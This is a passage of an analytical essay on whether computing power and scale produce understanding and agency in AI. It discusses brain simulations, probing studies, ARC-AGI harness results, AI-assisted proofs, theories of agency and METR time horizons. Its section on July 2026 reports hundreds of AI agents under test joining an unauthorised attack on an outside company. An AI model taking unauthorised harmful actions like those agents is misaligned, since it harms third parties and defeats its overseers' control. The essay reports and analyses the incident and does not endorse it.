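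One Rubin chip may be able to do a brain's arithmetic, but it can't hold all the data a brain may have to store. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich calculated that he would need 10,000 terabytes to store the connection strengths in his simulation of a brain. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing that much would take about 35,000 chips. Even at one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would take about 350.

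In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Los Alamos used it largely to simulate nuclear weapons, and it showed no sign of intelligence. Unless Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain is far too low, this refutes the idea that computing power alone is enough for intelligence, though few people have held the idea in so simple a form.

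Roadrunner may have had enough power to run a mind, but it had far too little to train one with current methods, so it doesn't refute the idea that power plus training is sufficient. Training takes much more computation than running a trained system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. At Roadrunner's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the language-model training run described earlier, of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would last 200 years.

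The same arithmetic gives a comparison with human learning. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's central estimate a brain gets through

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOPs

by the age of thirty, about a sixth of what that language model's training took. This fits Sutskever's suspicion that people have a better way of learning. But Carlsmith's range would allow anything from 10²² to 10²⁶, and the sum leaves out whatever evolution had already built in.

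### Simulating brains

Moravec's crudest route to a thinking machine was to copy a brain neuron by neuron. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* should be the easiest case, because it has 302 neurons and biologists published their wiring diagram in 1986. Any laptop has enough computing power for the task, but forty years later nobody has a simulation that does everything the worm does.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another or whether it excites or inhibits it. It also omits the chemicals that neurons release to act on others at a distance. In 2024 a team in Beijing simulated a worm that wriggled towards food in a virtual world. They modelled 136 of its neurons and adjusted the connections until the activity resembled recordings from real worms.

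In 2024, Philip Shiu and his colleagues published a model that predicts part of what a fruit fly does from the wiring of its brain alone. The adult brain has nearly 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections, and the model gives every neuron the same simple rule for when to fire. When the researchers switched on the simulated cells that taste sugar, activity spread to those that make a fly extend its mouthparts. The model has no body, hormones or learning, and its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them.

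In November 2025, a group from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. It has about 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on the Fugaku supercomputer. Its neurons are much more detailed than those in the fly model, but it leaves out the rest of the brain, where most of a mouse's neurons are, and its connections don't change with experience.

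Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist, but they resemble real brains less than smaller simulations do. In 2005, Izhikevich ran one with 100 billion neurons, and simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors. Carlsmith notes that Izhikevich couldn't store the connections, so his program had to regenerate them at every step and the simulated brain couldn't learn. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai later simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, using brain scans as a guide to how regions connect. Such scans can't show individual synapses, and nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain, so more computing power could not have made either simulation a copy of a particular person's brain.

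## Whether the largest AI systems understand

Researchers can judge a simulated brain by comparing it with a real one, but a language model isn't a copy of anything, so they have to judge whether it understands from what it does and what they can find inside it. The three positions differ on what would count as evidence of understanding.

People who think computing power brings intelligence equate understanding with competence. On this view, a system understands addition if it can add, spot a mistake in someone else's sum, and use addition on a problem nobody has shown it. Good results on unfamiliar tasks would therefore be enough to show that a system understands.

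People who think the program is missing want more than right answers, because a system could produce those with many separate tricks. They look for a compact picture of how something works that the system can use elsewhere, new skills learned from little experience or, in Deutsch's case, explanations that nobody had before. Researchers could in principle find evidence of all of these by testing and inspecting the system.

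Searle's view can't be tested in this way, because his Chinese room already gives perfect answers. He would want to know that the machine had whatever powers let a brain understand.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller took a position between these last two views. They argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, though they had no objection to computers as such. They distinguished form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker is trying to communicate.

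In their example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict how one of them will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk well because it has listened to so much of it. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks as a defence. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

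Bender and Koller predicted poorly what models trained on text would fail to do. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", got nonsense, and argued that such sums were beyond any model that learned only from text. GPT-3, released the same year and also trained on text, got practically every two-digit addition right after seeing a few examples. Today's models also give sensible advice about bears, which the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could not. The octopus learned from the messages of only two people, while a language model trains on trillions of words, many of them written by people who have encountered bears. How much a system can learn from text alone seems to depend a great deal on the amount of text, which is a point in favour of scale.

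But Bender and Koller could say that good advice about bears is still only form. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen replied that words can refer to things through the community that uses them. Most people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet their word "elm" refers to elms, because they learned it from people who learned it from others in contact with the trees. A model's words may refer in the same way. This seems right about reference, but someone who repeats a sentence in a language they don't know may also refer to elms without understanding the sentence.

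Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another. Nobody can point at a prime number, for example, and a system that represented how primes relate to division, factors and other numbers would not obviously be missing anything. The argument is less convincing for concepts like the smell of smoke, which people know through their senses.

Bender and Koller accepted that training on more than text might supply meaning, and developers now do this routinely. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model that had learned from web pages and pictures and trained it to control a robot arm. The result, RT-2, succeeded in 62 per cent of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 per cent for the robot's previous system. When the researchers asked what it could use as a hammer, it chose a rock. Developers also run the programs that language models write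 and use the scored results to train the models, which connects the code to something besides more code. Whether or not the octopus argument is sound, it therefore no longer applies to the largest systems. Searle's answer to the robot reply still applies, since he would say that a camera only sends the computer more symbols.

### Models of a board and of the planets

We would expect a system that understands a board game to keep track of the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with Othello, a game in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's. They trained a small transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to suggest legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time.

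They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent when the first network was untrained. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity to match a board with one disc flipped. The network's suggested moves changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the network had built something like a board from lists of moves alone, and was using it.

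Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that such pictures can contain much less than a model's predictions suggest. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The program recovered this law from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and speeds. From the transformer it recovered nonsensical laws that differed between samples of solar systems.

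They found something similar in Othello. Their models tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves. Information about which moves are allowed is enough to predict a legal next move, but counting the discs requires the full board.

These results support the view that good prediction isn't enough for understanding. This is not very surprising, since astronomers predicted eclipses for centuries before Newton. The remedy is less clear. Ziming Liu and colleagues reported in 2026 that modest changes to the training brought a transformer much closer to Newtonian mechanics. A model given a long history of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse to them. When the researchers gave the model only the most recent positions, it had to compute how the planet's motion was changing, and its internal activity came to represent forces. So the failure came from the training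 method and not from a shortage of compute, although the correction was much smaller than the missing idea Deutsch has in mind.

### Explaining a concept and using it

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, including Vafa, looked for a similar gap in large language models. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, agreed that it didn't. The researchers called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

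Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then checked whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could also use it. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing, the models' error rate was 0.55 at telling real examples from false ones and 0.40 at producing or editing examples.

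The finding matters because exams rely on pupils misunderstanding things in familiar ways. A teacher can infer from a few good answers that a pupil understands, because teachers choose questions that expose those misunderstandings. If a model can misunderstand in ways no pupil would, the same answers are much weaker evidence that it understands. Hardly anyone who can explain rhyme fails to find a rhyme for "out", although people do sometimes fail to apply what they can define, and psychologists commit the biases they lecture about. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be much lower now, but the warning about exams would still apply.

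Tests of whether models can work out what other people believe or want show a similar pattern. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reviews studies in which GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on most of these tasks, and another in which models scored much lower when the questions were reworded. Bakshi leaves the matter open, which seems reasonable because the studies measured different things.

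### Tracing the steps inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained network gets its answers. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced the steps inside the model. They found activity that represented Texas, which led to activity for Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. Evidently the model had taken two steps rather than relying only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, and the researchers had changed the first step and left the second intact.

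They also examined how it added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the answer's rough size, another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This suggests how Potemkin understanding might arise. A model learns to explain addition from people's explanations but learns to add by getting sums right, so the two need not match. People's accounts of their own thinking are often wrong too, but a pupil who describes carrying the 1 has usually done so.

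Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the same model determines where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to learn how long each token is. They found that it keeps a running count of characters, which it represents as a position along a curve, and compares the count with the line width, although nobody had programmed it to do this.

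Such findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only stitch together phrases they have seen. But they show particular mechanisms and do not establish how much of a model's behaviour works this way. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the clear cases are the ones people hear about.

### Learning new skills

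The computer scientist François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline, his formula averages over many tasks:

intelligence ≈ (skill reached × how far the task is from what the system has met) / (prior knowledge + experience)

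A chess program that has played a billion games has a large denominator and so gets little credit for winning.

To apply this definition, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The puzzles need only knowledge that small children have, such as counting and the idea that objects hold together. Language models did very badly at first. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored about 88 per cent in December 2024. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the same test and 90.4 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

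ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the aim and plan how to reach it. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs. People can solve every game. The best AI system at release scored 0.50 per cent under the scoring that ARC Prize adopted in April. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July.

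In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

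| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the neutral one. The run that scored 99.9 per cent in OpenAI's harness cost about $19,000, while the run that scored 62.7 per cent in the neutral one cost about $26,000. On games that Astra solved in both, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with OpenAI's harness.

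A change in the software around the model raised its score by 37 points while using less computation and leaving its parameters unchanged. This is a very clear case of improvement through a better program rather than more computing power. But the change was simple, and it would have done little for a model that couldn't work out the games at all.

Which score to use depends on what counts as the thinker. Critics quoted the lower figure against OpenAI, and ARC Prize says a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But a person playing the game doesn't forget their train of thought after every move and start again from notes. The Standard harness gives a fair comparison between models, and the adapter arguably gives a fairer one between Astra and people. This is much like the dispute over whether to look for understanding in the man in Searle's room or in the whole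 system.

Other models gained from better harnesses too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Sol had already solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, so its low score on children's puzzles had confused the company. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with a harness Strands built, though the company is reporting on its own product. If the score is correct, much of the apparent jump between July and September came from harnesses rather than better models.

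More surprisingly, with the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize, which had tested about 500 members of the public, had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they won. In its notes from the Standard runs, Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand it invented as it played, and used them to plan its moves.

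This satisfies part of Chollet's definition very well. It doesn't show that Astra meets the rest, because the number of actions measures only experience within the game, while his denominator also includes everything the system had before it started playing. Astra had a vast amount of training, and developers can practise on the public games even though the test uses hidden ones. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

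GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model, as GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi found that the newer model had become more intelligent but in many ways less useful, which is a problem for anyone who ranks systems on a single scale.

### New mathematics

Research mathematics is a reasonable place to test Deutsch's demand for new explanations, because it produces new theorems that other people can check.

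FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems compiled for Epoch AI. The best system solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. Some of the original problems were faulty, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections couldn't explain most of the rise. Even a perfect score wouldn't meet Deutsch's demand, however, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

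On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results on open problems. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

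OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two relied on that argument. It revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Many of the others have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but a mathematician still needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

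The best-checked result came from a different company, Anthropic. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist there, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. A proof would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof was released only as computer code, without a paper.

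The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof's 17 million lines of code in a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and not an easier one that looks similar. Several independent programs checked the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance, so the listing doesn't reflect doubt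 about the proof.

The proof also bears on an argument in OpenAI's manuscripts that Riemann's function has no zeros whose real part is above 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis puts the real part of every non-trivial zero at 1/2, so the conclusion is true, although this doesn't show that OpenAI's argument is sound. OpenAI also announced in September that a model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours plus 17 for formalising and checking. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, accused the company of using their ideas, which it denies. If they are right, the result is poor evidence of what the model could discover alone.

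It is hard to say how much of the Riemann proof was Claude's. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with choosing the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and that he admits he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics involved. He works for the company that makes Claude, which could be a reason to overstate its part, but authors don't usually understate their own understanding of their greatest result.

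Deutsch could answer that a proof isn't an explanation. Seventeen million lines of code establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true without telling anyone why. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts have the same fault, and one mathematician found a paper on a favourite problem so unclear that he would have rejected it from a journal. The distinction is fair, but it is getting harder to rely on. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that by late November Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to explain the "new ideas" in it. If the ideas are new and many of them came from Claude, Deutsch would have to argue that a system can have new mathematical ideas without creating explanations, and say how the two differ.

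### Which sceptical predictions failed

Sceptics' predictions about particular tasks have mostly been wrong. Models trained on text learned to add, and an AI system explored unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. Penrose's belief that computers lack mathematical insight also looks much less plausible than it did. The Riemann proof doesn't strictly refute his argument, which concerns truths that a formal system can't prove, because the proof lies within such a system. But people found the argument attractive largely because computers seemed to have no mathematical insight.

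Sceptics did better when they predicted how a system would fail or what it would take to improve it. Chollet doubted that larger models trained on more text would learn to solve new kinds of problem, and in March 2026 models not trained to reason still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Progress came when developers trained models to reason before answering. Vafa and colleagues were right that a model can predict accurately with a poor grasp of the cause. The Potemkin results bear out the older suspicion that fluent explanation is poor evidence of understanding, at least for the models of early 2025.

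No behavioural test could decide whether Searle is right. If Astra mastered every game and Claude proved every remaining conjecture, he would still say that they had only manipulated symbols well. Looking inside the models doesn't settle the question either. If researchers found that a network's activity contained a perfect model of the Othello board or a representation of Newton's law, Searle would count it as more syntax, and someone who thinks understanding is competence would already have been satisfied by the network's performance.

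## Whether scaling produces agency

Companies now use language models to do work such as writing and running programs, whether or not the models understand anything. The companies call these systems agents but define the word differently. OpenAI means systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf. Anthropic means systems in which the model directs its own process and its use of tools, as Lassiter and Bent report in *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

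Many artificial agents already exist by either definition. But people who ask whether a machine could be an agent usually want to know whether it could pursue goals, as an animal does and a printer doesn't. On a functional account, a system pursues a goal if it chooses actions for their expected effect on that goal. On a biological account, it must also maintain itself and have something to lose.

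### Choosing actions for their effects

A bird that likes the taste of red pellets learns to peck at them. The philosopher Fred Dretske counts the pecking as an action because the bird has learned to peck when something in its visual system responds to red pellets. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that this account would also make the image classifier AlexNet an agent, since it learned to answer "panda" when a certain pattern of activity occurred inside it. But AlexNet's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it could never learn to give one answer now in order to do better later.

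A program can learn to do that through reinforcement learning. In one method, Q-learning, it keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After acting, it corrects the estimate by this error:

error = *R* + *γ* × *Q*(next) − *Q*(now)

*R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(now) is its estimate for the action it took, and *Q*(next) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The number *γ* is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

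Suppose that in a video game, opening a door scores 10 points and ends the game, while picking up the key scores nothing. All the estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by the full error. Once it has opened the door, its estimate for doing so is 10. The next time it picks up the key, the error is

0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9

The program now has a high estimate for picking up the key, even though doing so has never earned it a point. Butlin calls behaviour learned this way instrumental, and he thinks it makes the program an agent. In 2015 a program that used Q-learning reached human-level performance on Atari games.

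Butlin still counts a program as an agent after its training ends, because its outputs still result from that training. By the same reasoning, a program that has only learned to copy an agent's moves isn't an agent, even if it behaves identically. This is awkward because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so two models might do the same job in the same steps and only one would be an agent. Butlin explains well how a machine can come to have a goal, but his distinction wouldn't help much in predicting what either model would do.

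*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) gives another functional account, which defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. Deep Blue did this whenever it searched, so it would presumably qualify. Butlin would exclude it, because its programmers had supplied the rules and it didn't learn. The Atari program might not meet the 2026 definition, since it learned which moves led to higher scores without learning to predict the next screen.

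### Staying alive

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that only living things are agents, because they make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell is carefully regulated, and a membrane made from the cell's own products regulates it. Each process depends on the others. A hurricane also keeps going for a while by using energy, but it doesn't build the parts that sustain it.

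A cell's basic goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. A bacterium pursues this goal when it swims towards food, without needing to think. Jaeger holds that a program's goals always come from someone else, even when developers set them indirectly through training. He adds that engineers keep software separate from hardware, while a cell's genes help make the machinery that reads them.

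He writes that "agency is not a matter of size or scale". In his view it depends on how a system is organised, so no number of parameters could produce it. He grants that computers can imitate self-making systems, but he thinks the imitation would always be incomplete. If anyone ever creates AGI, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

Jaeger is right that a language model has nothing at stake in the way that a starving bacterium does. It is less clear that agency requires such a stake. People pursue many goals that don't help them survive, and some die for those goals. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives and others of the same species. That may explain how people came to have such goals, but it doesn't show that something with a different history can't have goals.

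He also draws conclusions about competence that his definition doesn't support. He says that general intelligence requires coping with ambiguity and setting one's own goals, and that programs can do neither. But language models cope with ambiguous words, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the aims of games that came without instructions. Inferring a game designer's aim is different from having a goal of one's own, but it is enough for a great deal of useful work.

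Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, agree that language models lack a living body. But they suggest that a person and a model working together can produce a form of agency closer to intention than any that people got from earlier tools.

The two accounts give these verdicts on particular cases:

| System | Butlin's functional account | Jaeger's biological account |
|---|---|---|
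| Thermostat | No, because it hasn't learned | No, because people gave it its purpose |
| Chess program that searches using supplied rules | No, because it plans without having learned | No, because people chose the goal of winning |
| Chess program that learned by playing itself | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Bacterium | Probably not, if it inherits its responses | Yes |
| Language model trained only to predict text | No | No |
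| Language-model agent trained by reinforcement on long tasks | Yes | No |

The bacterium is less of a problem for Butlin than it may seem. He leaves biological cases for later work, but says it would count in favour of his account if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms didn't.

### Sutton's objection

Sutton called language models a dead end in September 2025, in an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, although many people cite his bitter lesson as a reason to build larger ones. He follows McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He argued that predicting text is not a goal, because a system that only predicts the next token does not affect what that token will be.

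He also argued that a model trained on text learns what a person said in a situation, not what happened as a result. It therefore has no standard for the right thing to say. If a user's reply is unexpected, the model doesn't change, whereas an animal would learn from the surprise.

Butlin reached much the same conclusion about models that only predict text. During training, the model's guess doesn't affect which word comes next, because that word is taken from the text. When the trained model generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it never learned to choose a word for its effect on later ones.

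Patel replied that developers do more than train models to predict text. He said that a model that performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Training on text lets it get some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those. Sutton partly conceded this, saying that in mathematics such systems can have the goal of finding a proof, which people have in some way given them. But he thought mathematics was more like planning than like learning how the physical world behaves.

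Tool use strengthens Patel's reply. Suppose a model writes a program, runs it, gets an error message, changes the program and receives a reward if the final version passes its tests. Each output affects the model's next input, and training favours the steps that lead to success, so this meets Butlin's conditions. The developers chose the goal, but Sutton can't object to that, because he says rewards are arbitrary and could be winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel.

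A chatbot trained only on people's ratings of single answers is a borderline case of agency. If a whole answer counts as one output, that output affects no later input, and the chatbot resembles a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin says such programs generally aren't agents. If each word counts as an output, earlier words affect later ones, and the case for calling the chatbot an agent is stronger.

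Sutton's remaining objection is mostly about learning. He wants a system that keeps learning for as long as it is in use, because nobody can teach it in advance about every client and workplace it will meet. Current models can keep notes, but their parameters usually stay fixed while they work. This seriously limits how well they pursue goals, but it doesn't show that they have no goals.

### How long a task AI agents can finish

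The best-known measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, over a hundred in all, and records how long they take. It estimates the times for the rest. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as

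chance of success = S(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so *h* is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. In 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which amounts to at least eight doublings in about three years. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it is unclear how far the model's horizon exceeded that.

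Some doublings were also easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ very little in difficulty for AI. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of that range, so about three of the eight doublings were comparatively easy.

METR says that people often misread the measure. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours. The people METR times are more like new hires, with little knowledge of the project, so it also doesn't mean that an agent can do two days of an experienced employee's work. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI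 are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that the horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

METR's time-horizon measure bears on agency in the functional sense. METR uses "long task" to mean work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems and an agent has to choose steps for what they make possible later. It doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a long task. But a model that had only learned to copy such behaviour would get the same score. METR also supplies the goal of every task, so a long horizon can't show that a system would adopt a goal nobody had given it.

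*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This fits Jaeger's claim that programs do badly when nobody has defined the problem for them. But a simpler explanation is that developers find it hard to use reinforcement learning when they can't easily tell success from failure.

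### Size, training or software

If Butlin is right, a text predictor wouldn't become an agent just by getting bigger. A version of GPT-3 with a thousand times as many parameters would still have learned from text that its predictions couldn't affect. Agency would have to come from a different kind of training or from the software around the model.

Model size still matters in practice, because reinforcement learning works by rewarding successes, and a model that almost never completes a task leaves almost nothing to reward. Larger models trained on more text may therefore have made this kind of training possible without being agents themselves.

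Software can supply other parts. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe a language model as a function from text to text, with no memory between uses. Programmers turn it into a language agent by adding stored notes, a loop that calls the model repeatedly, descriptions of its surroundings, a way to act on its outputs and often a list of goals. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) thought that language models weren't yet agents but that such additions might make them agents. Butlin similarly allows that if a chatbot could predict how a user would respond to each possible remark, it would need only a way to evaluate the results and choose accordingly to become an agent.

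The additions may not be enough. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that these systems lack the stable identity and consistency we expect of an agent. The criticism matters most for goals that take weeks, because a system that loses track of its goal can't keep pursuing it.

Researchers could separate the causes by training models of several sizes, each with and without reinforcement learning, and running them all on the same tasks with the same software. No published study appears to have done this for long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. Any of these improvements could come from a larger model or from better training.

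Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR tested most models with the same surrounding software, which suggests that the growth came mainly from the models. But METR now chooses software to suit each model, so the comparison is only rough. When METR (2026) retested 14 models with a new set of tasks and new software for running the tests, most results stayed within the earlier margins of error. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, however, showed that better software can greatly raise an unchanged model's scores.

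*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without writing out its reasoning before it answers, Astra can do tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Forecasters using data up to April 2026 had expected the best models to take until the end of the decade to reach about 30 minutes. So models have improved quickly even at tasks they do without written reasoning. But the test used different tasks from METR's, and it can't show whether the improvement came from size or training.

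The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. Training compute may still have driven much of the underlying growth, and the scores measure general ability rather than agency.

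### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents under test joined an unauthorised attack on an outside company. On the functional account, the agents were pursuing a goal if they had learned to choose steps that lead to success and joined the attack because they expected it to help. This would be true even though nobody had asked them to attack anyone, just as a program rewarded for opening a door can learn to get the key without being told to.

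On Jaeger's account, only the people involved acted, and the attack was a dangerous failure of their tools. He could accept that the damage was real and that those people were responsible for preventing it. But calling the systems tools does little to explain why so many of them took steps that nobody had authorised. On the functional account, investigators at least know to examine which behaviour was rewarded in training and what goal the agents were given in the test.

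## What each view implies for catastrophic risk

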